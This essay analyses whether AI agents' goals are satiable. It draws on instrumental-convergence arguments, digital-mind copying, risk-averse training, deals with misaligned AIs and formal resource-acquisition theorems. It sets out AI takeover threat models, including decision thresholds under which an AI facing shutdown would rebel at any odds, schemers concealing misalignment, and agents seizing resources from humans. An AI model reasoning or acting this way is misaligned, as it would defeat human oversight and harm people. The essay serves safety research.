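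Critics reply that the view faces a dilemma over pain. If repeated pains count, it treats pleasure and pain differently without a convincing reason. If they don't, the view implies that two people who have each had one pleasure and one equally strong pain will have equally good lives, even if the first then repeats the pleasure forever and the second repeats the pain forever.

Even if Bramble is right, a welfare-summing agent still wouldn't be satiated, because when somebody has run out of new pleasures, the agent can create another being for whom the same pleasures are new. The limit on repetition within a life caps total welfare only if repetition across lives also counts for nothing.

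### Counting copied digital minds

Recent work on digital minds has mostly left open how to count copies. For the expert survey in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad looked for a suitable definition of a single mind but didn't find one. They left the term undefined, judging that most answers wouldn't depend much on it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers counting individuals, but this is hard because the same hardware can run several models, and a system can move between machines or split into several. Counting computations instead avoids the question of identity but requires deciding how much computation amounts to one mind.

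*How to Count AIs* (2026), which is mainly about legal liability, counts AI agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. This is a sensible way to decide who is responsible for an action, but two exact copies have the same beliefs and desires, and it doesn't follow that they share one experience. Copies can also be less complete, as when a developer copies a model's weights but not its instructions or the conversation so far. One system may also contain several minds. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) credits David Chalmers with drawing attention to the question of how many subjects a single AI system supports.

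Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a rule that gives no credit for exact copies. It describes what an AI has reason to want for itself, and is not a theory of impartial value. The AI adds up everyone's welfare, weighting each being by how much of the AI's own "pattern" (its memories, traits and relationships) that being carries. Beings that carry the same piece of the pattern divide the credit for it. A thousand identical copies with a welfare of 10 each therefore get a weight of 1/1,000 each, and the total is

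1,000 × (1/1,000) × 10 = 10

On this view, a thousand identical copies of an AI have the same total welfare as one copy. Hendrycks compares shutting down 999 of them to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. Making each copy slightly different doesn't raise the total either, because the new details aren't part of the original pattern. At any moment the copies' weights add up to at most 1, so the total can't exceed the welfare of the best-off copy. More resources help the AI only if they raise the welfare of individual copies or make the pattern last longer.

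### Why 399 bits are enough

*The Universe of Minds* (2014) points out that if a single fact is enough to distinguish two minds, anyone can make a new one by copying an old one and adding 1 to its favourite number. A welfare-summing agent that accepts Unification could then easily keep adding welfare by making happy minds this way.

Suppose the total computation available is 10^120 operations and, unrealistically, that each operation could support a whole mind. A string of 399 bits could then give every mind a distinct state, since 10^120 is about 2^398.6. The more realistic total of 4 × 10^93 lives needs only 311 bits. Even if a human-like mind running at 10^17 operations a second processed all 399 bits every second, it would need only about four parts in a thousand trillion more computation. The agent's returns would be linear, with a slope lower by that same fraction.

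The bits have to affect what each mind experiences, because Unification is about experiences and a number in unused memory wouldn't change them. They also have to do so all the time, or the minds would have identical experiences most of the time. A background wall of 20 by 20 tiles, each in one of two shades, would provide 400 bits if the mind took in the whole pattern. MacAskill considered basing the value of variety on Unification and saw that it leads to a vast number of lives like these, which differ only in trivial details.

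The trick could fail in two ways. First, in an infinite universe, every variant already exists somewhere, so under Unification the agent can't add anything however many bits it uses. If the universe is finite but very large, using more bits solves the problem, since every ten bits multiply the number of variants by about a thousand. Second, Unification might also apply to parts of an experience. The joy in all these minds would then be one joy, and only the patterns on the wall would be new, so the agent would have to vary the joy itself.

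### A discount for similarity

Kent argues that anyone who gives no value to exact copies should give very little to near copies. Suppose two copies of Alice's life differ only because a glitch briefly changes the shade of one pixel in her visual field. The glitch hardly affects the value of her life, so it can't make a copy that would otherwise add no value count in full. An agent who gives no value to exact copies therefore needs some measure of how different two lives are, and a rule under which similar lives add less.

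Forethought's proposal uses a map of all possible kinds of experience, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up a small area around it, and the more light an area already has, the less another experience adds. The value of a world is the total brightness of this map minus that of a similar map for bad experiences. In a simplified version with nine squares, each worth at most 1, a world with only one kind of life is worth less than 6 however many copies it contains, while a varied world can approach 9. Unlike Unification, the proposal gives the second identical life almost as much value as the first. The discount becomes large only when an area is crowded, and is almost the same for exact and near copies.

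A simpler model shows when such a goal is satiable. Suppose there are M clearly different kinds of good life, all equally good and equally costly, and that n lives of one kind are together worth Kn/(n + K). The first life of a kind is worth about 1, and no number of them is worth more than K. An agent that can support R lives does best to divide them equally among the kinds, which gives

V(R) = MK × R / (R + MK)

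The value reaches half of its upper limit when R = MK and 90% when R = 9MK. When R is below about a tenth of MK, the value is nearly linear in R.

The table assumes K is 1,000 and that the agent could support up to 10^39 lives, the earlier estimate for biological humans. M depends on how many yes-or-no features clearly distinguish one kind of life from another. The last column gives the smallest guaranteed share of resources that the agent would accept instead of a coin flip for everything or nothing.

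| Features that matter | Kinds of life (M) | Value with 1% of resources, relative to having all | Sure share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 99.99% | 0.00013% |
| 113 | 1.0 × 10^34 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 1.7% | 36% |
| 133 | 1.1 × 10^40 | 1.0% | 50% |

The number of kinds of life doubles with every feature that can distinguish them, so a small disagreement about what makes lives different can greatly change how much an agent wants. The goal is satiable with 100 features but practically linear with 133.

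Two lives may have to differ in many features to count as different kinds. This requirement reduces M, but often not by enough to matter. By a standard result in coding theory, about 2,100 features allow 10^120 lives, any two of which differ in at least a quarter of the features. If any two had to differ in 60% of the features, there could be at most six kinds, however many features there were. That threshold is implausibly strict, since two lives chosen at random would differ in only about half.

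Forethought suggests that a nearly ideal world might need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, and gives an example in which it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies of one kind to get halfway to the limit on that kind's value. If the number of kinds (M) is 10^24 and the number of copies needed to get halfway (K) is 10^36, MK is about 10^60. An agent with that goal would value extra lives practically linearly if it could support only 10^39 biological lives, but would have nearly everything it wanted long before it reached 4 × 10^93 digital ones.

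No experiment could determine these numbers. MacAskill leaves open whether the distances on the map match any independent notion of similarity, and allows people to choose them so that the theory has plausible implications. Kent is wary of applying any such measure to living people, because it could become a coded way of dehumanising some group, and suggests treating any two existing humans as infinitely different for all practical purposes. If that also held for every human life an agent could create, the discount would never apply, and an agent that filled the universe with ordinary people would have a linear goal.

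### If copies count in full

If Duplication is true and every copy is worth as much as the original, the agent has no reason to spend resources on variety. Kent notes that scanning each person's brain and making the software efficient is necessary only once, however many times the software runs. Suppose this takes 99 times the resources needed to run one life. With enough resources to run a million lives, an agent could make 999,901 copies of one person, or only 10,000 different people. Total value rises almost linearly with resources under both plans, but 100 times as fast under the first.

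Even if variety required no extra resources, the agent would run only the most efficient mind, however small its advantage. If one mind produced 1.001 units of welfare per unit of resources and another produced 1.000, the agent would never run the second. Kent warns that an AI told to maximise the number of emulated human lives would find the life that is easiest to emulate and run it everywhere.

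One reader of MacAskill's replies thought this less troubling if welfare depends on relationships with people unlike oneself. The agent would then have to copy whole communities, and perhaps an improved version of the Earth. Each copy would be larger, but value would still grow in proportion to the number of copies.

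## Informal arguments that almost any goal calls for more resources

Copies of a happy community and paperclips both take matter and energy to make. In a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, similarly argues that a powerful AI could be deadly without disliking anyone, because people's bodies contain atoms that it could use for something else. If nearly every goal leads an agent to seek resources without end, welfare-summing goals are not special in this respect. The best-known arguments that nearly every goal has this effect are informal. They make a good case that almost any agent has *some* use for more resources, but further argument is needed to show that the agent would run a serious risk to get them.

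### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He summarised this in a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The argument starts with any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Such a system will waste resources if its preferences are inconsistent. For example, if it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will drive in circles. A system that can modify itself will try to remove such flaws, and in the limit it will maximise expected utility. For almost all goals, it can then do better with more space, time, free energy and matter, so it will try to acquire them. Unless its utility function gives weight to other people, it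 has no reason to avoid harming them.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot benefits from more computing power and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It does better to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from getting them. Most resources are in space, so it has a reason to explore space before anyone else does. If others already own what it needs, it can try to get it through trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder.

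The goal of playing as many chess games as possible has no upper limit. If every game takes the same resources and counts equally, the robot's utility is linear in resources, like that of an agent that sums welfare. A robot that only wanted to win one game next Tuesday would also benefit from a faster processor, but its thousandth processor would hardly change its chance of winning. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a system should divide resources among its own parts so that an extra unit would add the same expected utility everywhere. If the robot applies the same reasoning to acquiring resources, it should stop when an extra unit would add too little expected utility to justify the effort and risk of getting it. A robot that only wants to win one game would reach that point early.

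### Bostrom's argument from cheap expansion

Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. People have good reasons to file their tax returns without feeling an urge to. His argument in *The Superintelligent Will* is about instrumental reasons, and he applies it mainly to a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

People accumulate much of their wealth for social reasons, such as gaining status and attracting friends and mates. Bostrom thinks an AI without these motives could still want far more than the computers needed to run its mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual world. He gives two reasons. First, with mature technology, an agent can turn basic resources into almost anything, including faster thought, new lives, backup systems and defences, and such projects could easily use up far more than one planet. Second, technology makes resources easier to acquire.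 Once an agent can build a probe that copies itself, it can settle much of the observable universe with a single successful launch, as long as nobody else lives there. Even if the agent values the extra resources very little, they may still justify the launch.

This applies even to an agent that cares only about its home planet. It could use the rest of the cosmos to build computers that work out better ways to run the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. Since further resources keep getting easier to acquire, Bostrom thinks the agent might well go on acquiring them indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns.

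Bostrom lists some exceptions. An agent that lacks the technology to expand efficiently may find that expansion isn't worth the resources. A late starter may have nowhere to expand if competitors have already claimed everything within reach. An agent that is unsure whether other powerful agents exist faces strategic problems that Bostrom says nobody fully understands yet, and it might suspect that it lives in a simulation run by one of them.

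Expansion could also be dangerous for an agent that only wants to protect its home. Bostrom mentions that a world government unsure of its own stability might avoid developing technologies that would help rebels. Similarly, after millions of years of copying, a probe's descendants might have different goals from the agent that launched it and could come back as invaders. An agent with a linear goal would accept a small risk of this for a billion galaxies, but an agent that cares about one planet might not, since it values the galaxies only as protection.

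### Why 32 paperclips may not be enough

Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Although the goal is capped, the AI may keep using resources to check its work indefinitely. It can also build spare machines before it starts, in case the first one breaks. If the goal requires the paperclips to go on existing, it can guard them against fire and theft. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion". According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, the AI redirects most resources to infrastructure at our expense, which can happen even when its goal seems self-limiting.

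The expected value of such a goal is the probability that the agent achieves it. If more resources always raise that probability but never bring it to 1, V(R) is bounded but not capped. So a goal that looks capped when we list the outcomes it rewards may have no cap once we account for the agent's uncertainty.

The size of the gains still matters. Suppose there's a 1% chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, and each inspection has an independent 90% chance of catching the problem. After k inspections that find nothing, the chance of an undetected problem is about

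0.01 × 0.1ᵏ

Suppose also that getting the equipment for each inspection carries a one-in-a-million risk of ruining the project, perhaps because somebody notices and shuts the agent down. The agent then stops after four inspections. If the risk is a million times smaller, at one in a trillion, it still stops after only ten.

But real inspections are unlikely to be independent. If they all rely on the same faulty camera, repeating them is useless, and the agent has to find new kinds of evidence, which could take much more equipment. Suppose the chance of a problem falls only in inverse proportion to the resources spent on checking. Then reducing the risk of acquiring each unit of resources from one in a million to one in a trillion raises the amount the agent wants from 100 units to 100,000. If acquiring resources has no downside, the agent wants all the resources it can get under either assumption.

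Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for an agent that already has no rivals and can build probes with very few resources. It's much weaker for an AI that would have to take its resources from people who might fight back, since raising the probability of having 32 paperclips by one in a billion can't justify a war with even a slight chance of defeat.

Designers could also change the goal. If the AI cares even very slightly about something else, such as leaving the Earth as it is, that second goal will outweigh the benefit of the eleventh inspection. A deadline also helps, because if the AI only wants 32 paperclips to be on a certain desk at noon on Friday, nothing it does after noon affects whether it succeeds.

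Another option is to have the AI ignore small probabilities. In the first example, an AI that treats anything below one in a billion as zero would stop after eight inspections. But small risks add up. An agent that ignores any risk below one in a thousand would ignore a combined risk of about 63% if it faced a thousand independent risks just under that size. The rule also removes the AI's reason to acquire more without giving it a reason to leave things alone, so an AI indifferent between stopping and dismantling a planet might do either.

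### Shulman on cooperation and conflict

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the drives are less threatening in AI systems that are unsure whether they could defeat humanity than in very powerful systems. This is because a weaker AI is less likely to win and has less reason to fight rather than cooperate.

An AI that maximises expected utility compares three results, which are cooperation, successful aggression and failed aggression. If p is its chance of success, it attacks when

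p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

This is the same as saying that p must exceed

[U(cooperation) − U(failure)] / [U(success) − U(failure)]

If people would shut the AI down or change its goals whether or not it cooperates, cooperation is no better for it than a failed attack. The threshold is then zero, so the AI attacks however poor its chances are. If cooperation is nearly as good for it as victory, the threshold is close to 100%.

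Shulman suggests two ways to raise the threshold when no one can build robustly safe AI. Developers could build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and people could credibly commit to treating potentially threatening systems so well that they would gain little from victory. The second works poorly for a system with a linear goal, because people would have to hand over most of the universe to make cooperation nearly as good as victory. In 2011 Shulman and Anna Salamon proposed risk-averse preferences as a safety technique.

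### Keeping 1% or gambling on everything

Suppose an AI controls 1% of the reachable resources and could gamble on getting the rest. If it succeeds it gets everything, and if it fails it is left with nothing. If nothing is worth 0 and everything is worth 1, the AI gambles when its chance of success is greater than the value of its 1%. Under the three example goals from the beginning, the linear agent gambles if its chance of success is above 1%, and the concave agent if it is above about 80%. The capped agent never gambles, because it already has 10,000 times as much as it needs.

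This assumes that the agent is sure to keep its 1%. If it keeps the whole 1% with probability s and otherwise loses all of it, every threshold is multiplied by s.

| Chance of keeping the 1% | Linear goal gambles above | Concave goal gambles above | Capped goal gambles above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 80% | never |
| 90% | 0.9% | 72% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 40% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 8% | 10% |

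The risk of losing what it has barely affects the linear agent, which would have gambled on poor odds anyway. But it can make the capped agent dangerous. If that agent thinks it will probably lose its millionth of the universe, and has a 60% chance of seizing everything, it will try. It has no use for the rest except to stop anyone else from threatening its share.

The table also assumes that an agent that seizes everything is sure to keep it. If it has a 10% chance of later losing everything, each threshold rises by about a ninth. The capped agent with an even chance of keeping its 1% would then need a 56% chance of success.

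Small annual risks add up when a goal has to stay satisfied for a long time. If an agent controls a millionth of the universe and has a 0.1% chance each year of losing it all, it has a 37% chance of keeping its share for 1,000 years and less than a 0.005% chance of keeping it for 10,000 years. An agent that needs its share for 10,000 years would therefore accept a gamble at almost any odds, while one that can finish its work in a year would be very cautious.

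The kind of loss the agent fears makes a big difference. If it is certain to lose 99% of its holdings, leaving it with 0.01% of the universe, the linear agent's threshold falls from 1% to 0.01% and the concave agent's from 80% to 60%. The capped agent still refuses every gamble, since it still has 100 times what it needs. It could also protect itself by dividing its original 1% into 10,000 separate stores, any one of which would be enough. This works well against accidents that strike one store at a time, but not against a rival who could take them all. People who want a satiable AI to stay peaceful therefore have to persuade it that they won't take all its stores.

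### Training AI systems to be risk-averse

Most recent proposals try to give AI systems a concave goal by training, so that a misaligned system would rather accept payment than rebel. Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion, which an agent has under the earlier function 1 − e^(−αw). Take α = 0.01 per dollar, and suppose the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of winning the universe if it rebels and only a 51% chance of being paid if it cooperates. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it prefer cooperating. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that comes to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

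The payment has to exceed

(1/α) × ln[p(payment) / (p(payment) − p(success))]

where p(payment) is the AI's estimate of the chance that it gets paid if it cooperates, and p(success) is its estimate of the chance that a rebellion succeeds. If it is 90% confident of payment, $82 is enough. At 50.1% it takes $622, and at 50% or below no amount works. The condition is the one for the capped agent in the table. The AI has to think that it's more likely to keep what it gets by cooperating than to win a rebellion. This can also protect people from outsiders who want to bribe the AI. An outsider could offer it the whole universe, but if it thinks there's at most a 50% chance that the outsider will deliver, it prefers a 51% chance of $394.

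Forethought wants the utility function to have an upper limit, because otherwise some prize would always be big enough to tempt the AI. Suppose an agent with the concave example goal holds a secure 1% of what it thought was the whole reachable universe, then discovers that the universe is a million times larger. A chance above 50% of winning everything would now tempt it, whereas before the discovery it needed 80%.

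Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because the AI may prefer a small, likely gain from stealing to a much larger but less certain payment for cooperating. If it can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, it cooperates at α = 0.01 but steals if α is above about 0.07. A much less risk-averse AI can still be open to deals. With α = 0.000001, it is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and its cooperation costs about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks a superintelligent worker would be well worth that.

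Payment might also persuade a misaligned AI to do its best work. Suppose completing some safety task would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. An AI with a linear goal would require almost 2% of the universe in return, while the AI with α = 0.01 would require $1.99.

These numbers depend on the AI being risk-averse about resources, not just about a score its developers assign. Forethought considers an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one equally. If it can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate, knows this and acts rationally, it must be risk-neutral about resources. Training that made it risk-averse would have to change one of these things. Forethought expects it to change the AI's values, because false beliefs or irrational choices would hurt its performance on other tasks. The same argument applies to welfare. An AI whose goal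 is linear in total welfare can't become risk-averse about resources and keep that goal, unless it becomes confused or stops maximising expected utility.

Forethought advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation, because the utility function has an upper limit but no lower one. An outcome 2,000 units below zero has a utility of about −485 million, while no good outcome has a utility above 1. The AI would therefore turn down a near-certainty of unlimited welfare to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that loss. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse.

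Forethought argues that fear of catastrophe also need not lead a risk-averse AI to take over, even if being in charge of everything would let it prevent catastrophes. Such an AI cares almost as much about making a catastrophe slightly less bad as about preventing it. In one example, an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. There's a 20% chance that 2,000 red ones will appear if it cooperates, and a 10% chance if it rebels. But if it cooperates, it will probably be paid enough to buy 394 blue paperclips, which removes about 98% of the loss in utility. It therefore still slightly prefers to cooperate. This again requires payment to be more likely than a successful rebellion.

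It is still uncertain whether training can produce such preferences at very high stakes. Developers can offer an AI real gambles over a few dollars, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* by using various methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small language model, choose cautiously at low stakes. According to Forethought, this caution carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes.

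*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) takes another approach, training a model to have certain character traits. This made models more risk-averse even without practice on the format of the test questions. Traits phrased as declarative statements worked better than traits phrased as procedures. The training also seemed to change other behaviour that matters for safety.

Forethought also suggests combining this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which already gives an AI a numerical reward for good performance. To make training for skill also train risk aversion, developers could pay the AI real money at the same time, with the payments calculated so that whatever raises its expected reward also raises its expected utility under the risk-averse function.

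Offering a deal doesn't help with an AI that is nearly certain it could take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* notes that powerful AIs whose preferences are sensitive to scale will ignore the offer and try to take over. It therefore recommends deals with weaker systems. In its fictional scenario, a misaligned model never tries to take over, and nobody discovers its misalignment. Its developer then deploys a more capable model, which eventually takes over. If the developer had paid the first model to reveal its misalignment, the developer might never have deployed the second.

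### Bargains between linear and satiable agents

A satiable agent is a good bargaining partner for a linear one. Suppose an agent with the linear goal and one with the capped goal could fight over the whole universe, each with an even chance of winning, and the loser would get nothing. As with the earlier coin flip, the linear agent would accept any guaranteed share above 50%, and the capped agent would accept any share above half of one millionth. If the capped agent gets 0.01% and the linear agent gets the rest, the capped agent has everything it wants and the linear agent has 99.99% of the value it could get. Both do about twice as well as they would on average by fighting.

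Such a deal exists even if the capped agent is weak. If its chance of winning is q, it needs a share of only q/1,000,000, while the linear agent would give up any share smaller than q to avoid fighting. With a 1% chance of winning, the capped agent could get between one hundred-millionth and 1% of the universe, depending on how well it bargains.

Two linear agents that want different uses for the same matter have much less to gain from a deal. If each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy nothing, no division gives both of them more than they expect from fighting. If the war would destroy 10% of the resources, both prefer any division between 45–55 and 55–45 to fighting. Overconfidence can easily prevent a deal. If each is 70% sure that it would win this war, each demands at least 63% of the resources, and they can't both get that. A capped agent that is 70% sure of winning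 still needs less than a millionth of the resources, so it can reach a deal even with an equally overconfident linear agent.

Two linear agents can sometimes gain by combining their goals instead of dividing the resources. Suppose one sums pleasure and the other sums satisfied desires. If some kind of life is 80% as good as the best possible one by both standards, they could fill the universe with such lives and get 80% each, instead of the 50% each would get by splitting it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason to expect the overlap between such goals to shrink. Hedonists and desire theorists currently agree on things like good health, but the better technology gets at producing exactly what each side wants, the more their ideal lives will differ. A life designed for pure bliss might contain hardly any desires. If the best compromise scores below 50% by both standards,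 both agents do better by dividing the resources. Forethought still regards some kind of trade or compromise as the most likely way to reach a mostly great future, under the right conditions.

Deals also need enforcement. A linear agent with 99.99% of the universe would gain a little by taking the last 0.01%. If it would lose everything in a failed attack, it attacks only when it is more than 99.99% sure of success, so the weaker side can deter it with only a small chance of doing enormous damage. But if it would lose just 1% of what it has, it attacks when it is more than about 99% sure.

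Agents that can change their own goals might solve this problem. Bostrom suggests that an agent could adopt keeping its past agreements as a final goal and let others verify that it has. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro credits Shulman with a version based on deterrence, in which an agent gives itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when doing so harms itself, and shows that desire to potential attackers. But both methods require others to see an agent's true goals, which is hard with current AI systems. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that competition may lead developers to rush towards superintelligence and skip safety work, which would leave less time to set up such arrangements.

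Satiable agents can also be impossible to satisfy with few resources if their goals concern what everyone else does. An agent that wants there to be no suffering anywhere may need very few resources for itself, but it cares how the linear agent uses every galaxy. The two could still agree if avoiding suffering reduced the linear agent's output only slightly. But if the linear agent wants paperclips and the other wants a universe without any, they have nothing to trade.

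Satiable agents can also end up competing for resources as linear agents do, if there are enough of them. One agent that needs a millionth of the universe is easy to satisfy, but a million of them need all of it, and any more than that can't all be satisfied. If satiable agents can copy themselves, and each copy wants its own share, a linear agent bargaining with them should settle how many there can be before agreeing to the size of each share.

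## A formal model of agents that add up value over regions

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that most agents have reason to acquire resources, but because they argued in prose, it is hard to tell what their argument assumes about the agent's goal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a small mathematical model in which the agent's goal is a sum of value over the regions of the universe. The model's theorems depend on this sum less than one might expect, although the sum makes the model seem well suited to goals that add up welfare.

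### Regions, actions and resources

The universe has n regions, and at each time step region i is in some state sᵢ. The agent chooses an action for every region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the action the agent takes there.

The agent also has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. Some actions are possible only in a region that has received the right resources. An action can use resources up, give them back or produce new ones, and whatever comes out of each region returns to the stock. The stock is the only link between regions. A resource can be anything that makes new actions possible, including energy, machines and technical knowledge. For example, the agent may be unable to affect a distant region until it has built a spacecraft.

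The agent's utility is

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where each term depends only on the final state of one region. The agent knows what every action will do and picks a strategy with the highest possible U. For a welfare-summing agent, Uᵢ would be the total welfare in region i. Only final states count, so the state would have to include a record of everyone who ever lived there.

The theorems use four definitions:

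- An agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same in every state of that region.
- A null action produces no new resources, though it may use some up.
- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action gives back all the resources it uses and at least one action also produces new ones.
- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no resources to start with.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later return more. Strictly, they fit the definition of a cheap lunch only if a time step is long enough for a panel to return the energy used to build it, because every action has to return what it used by the next step.

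### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to region i and has an optimal strategy b. If region i has a cheap lunch compatible with b, meaning that it needs only resources that b leaves unused or already sends to region i, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

To prove this, suppose b takes only null actions in region i (otherwise there is nothing to prove). Replace those actions with the cheap lunch. The lunch gives back everything it uses, so at every step the agent has at least the resources it would have had under b. It can therefore take the same actions in the other regions, which end up in the same states. Region i may end up in a different state, but the agent doesn't care about that, so the new strategy is as good as b. If the lunch is free, it is compatible with every strategy, so the result holds whatever the agent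 wants in the other regions.

Under Theorem 1, the agent may take resources from region i, but it may also leave them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a similar result for any set of options. If Π₁ is a set of available policies and Π₂ contains all of them and perhaps more, then

best value in Π₂ ≥ best value in Π₁

provided that the old options stay available and keep their values. The two sides can be equal, so extra options don't always give an agent something to gain.

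Theorem 2 adds the assumption that there is something to gain. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i provides the resources for some strategy b in the other regions, and that

U(b) > u

Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i. If the agent is indifferent to region i, that region contributes some constant k whatever happens there. The lunch and b together give U(b) + k. A strategy with only null actions in region i gets no new resources there, so its utility is at most u + k, which is less.

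Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about region i to some extent. Let Δ be the difference in Uᵢ between the region's best and worst states. If

U(b) > u + Δ

then every optimal strategy again includes a non-null action in region i. Even if the lunch leaves the region in its worst state and the alternative leaves it in its best, the agent loses at most Δ there and gains more than Δ elsewhere.

These conclusions do not establish how much an agent takes, which depends on the particular world. A non-null action is any action that produces some new resource, so an agent that put up one solar panel in the region and did nothing else there would satisfy all three theorems.

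### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example is a universe in which every region contains the same number of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit per region, which turns a 0 or a 1 permanently into X and yields one unit of energy. Burning is a "free lunch" because it requires no energy. The agent can also spend one unit of energy per region to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the weighted sum of the number of 1s in each region at the end, where region i has weight wᵢ.

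Suppose there are two regions of ten bits each. Region a has weight 1 and starts with ten 0s. Region h, where the humans live, starts with six 1s and four 0s. The agent starts with no energy.

Suppose the agent gives region h no weight. If it leaves region h alone, it has to burn five bits in region a to turn the other five into 1s, so u = 5. If it burns all ten bits in region h, it can turn every bit in region a into a 1, so u = 10. This meets the condition of Theorem 2, and in this example the agent strips region h completely.

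If region h has a weight of 0.1, its best state is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, so Δ = 1. Since 10 is greater than 5 + 1, Theorem 3 applies. The agent again burns everything in region h, including the six 1s it values. The table gives the best strategy for several weights.

| Weight of region h | What happens to region h | 1s at the end in h | 1s at the end in a | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
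| 0 | All ten bits burned | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | All ten bits burned | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | The four 0s burned, the 1s kept | 6 | 7 | 10.6 |
| 2 | The four 0s turned into 1s | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The agent spares the 1s in region h once the region's weight passes 0.5, because it can get energy by burning a 0 in region a instead. It loses only half a 1 by doing so, since two 0s in region a can always make one 1. Even above that weight, the agent still changes region h. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that whenever region h has a positive weight, at most one 0 remains there at the end. If there were two, the agent could burn one and use the energy to turn the other into a 1.

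Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the model gives no reason to expect a low weight for region h. Designers choose the weights and could easily make this one large, and resources would then flow into the humans' region, as in the last row. This is a fair criticism of the example, but a large weight helps people only if a 1 stands for something they want. Anyone attached to the 0s would be no better off with a weight of 2 than with 0.1.

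### What adding up contributes

The proof of Theorem 1 uses only one fact about the utility function, its indifference to region i, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out. The proof of Theorem 2 requires little more and would also work for an agent that cared about the average of the other regions, their product, or only the worst of them, as long as resources from region i made a strictly better result possible.

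That last condition can fail even for an agent that adds up value. If region a had started with only four 0s, four units of energy would have been enough to fill it with 1s. An agent with no interest in region h would need to burn only four of its bits and would have no use for the other six.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a related result without dividing the world into regions or assuming that value is a sum. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually leaves less for the others. If the robot's goal always rises with each attribute it includes, and the world settles into a final state, then every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little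 further to gain more of an included one.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. None of the four can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement pushes those two up to about 7.07 each and the other two down to zero, so the total falls to about 14.1. The result requires a goal that never stops rising as revenue and engagement increase, but the goal doesn't have to be a sum. Maximising revenue *times* engagement has the same effect, as does maximising a bounded goal whose value keeps rising as it approaches its limit.

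The sum matters more in Theorem 3, because it means that region i's worth can be written as a single number Δ, whatever happens elsewhere. This is separability applied to regions. Suppose region h has a value of 5 and region a has a value of 100, and stripping region h to zero would raise region a to 1,000. An agent that sums the two values would gain 895. An agent that values the universe by its worst region would lose 5, and no gain in region a could make up for that.

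A welfare-summing agent is never indifferent to a region that could contain beings with welfare, so Theorems 1 and 2 don't apply to it there. Theorem 3 could apply, but Δ is large if welfare counts equally everywhere. With equal weights in the two-region example, Δ is 10, and Theorem 3 doesn't apply because it would require 10 to be greater than 15. One of the agent's best strategies in this case takes no energy from region h. It burns seven bits in region a and uses the energy to turn three 0s in region a and four in region h into 1s. So the agent rebuilds the humans' region to serve a final goal about that region, not an instrumental one. It would have the same kind of reason to replace the humans with more efficient digital minds.

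An agent with a linear goal also behaves the same in this model as an agent with most concave goals. The model has no uncertainty, so an agent chooses the same strategies whether it maximises the total, its square root or the bounded function 1 − e^(−U). Thorstad's suggested remedies include bounding the agent's utility and making it averse to risk. Neither changes the agent's choices in this model if the bounded function always rises with the total.

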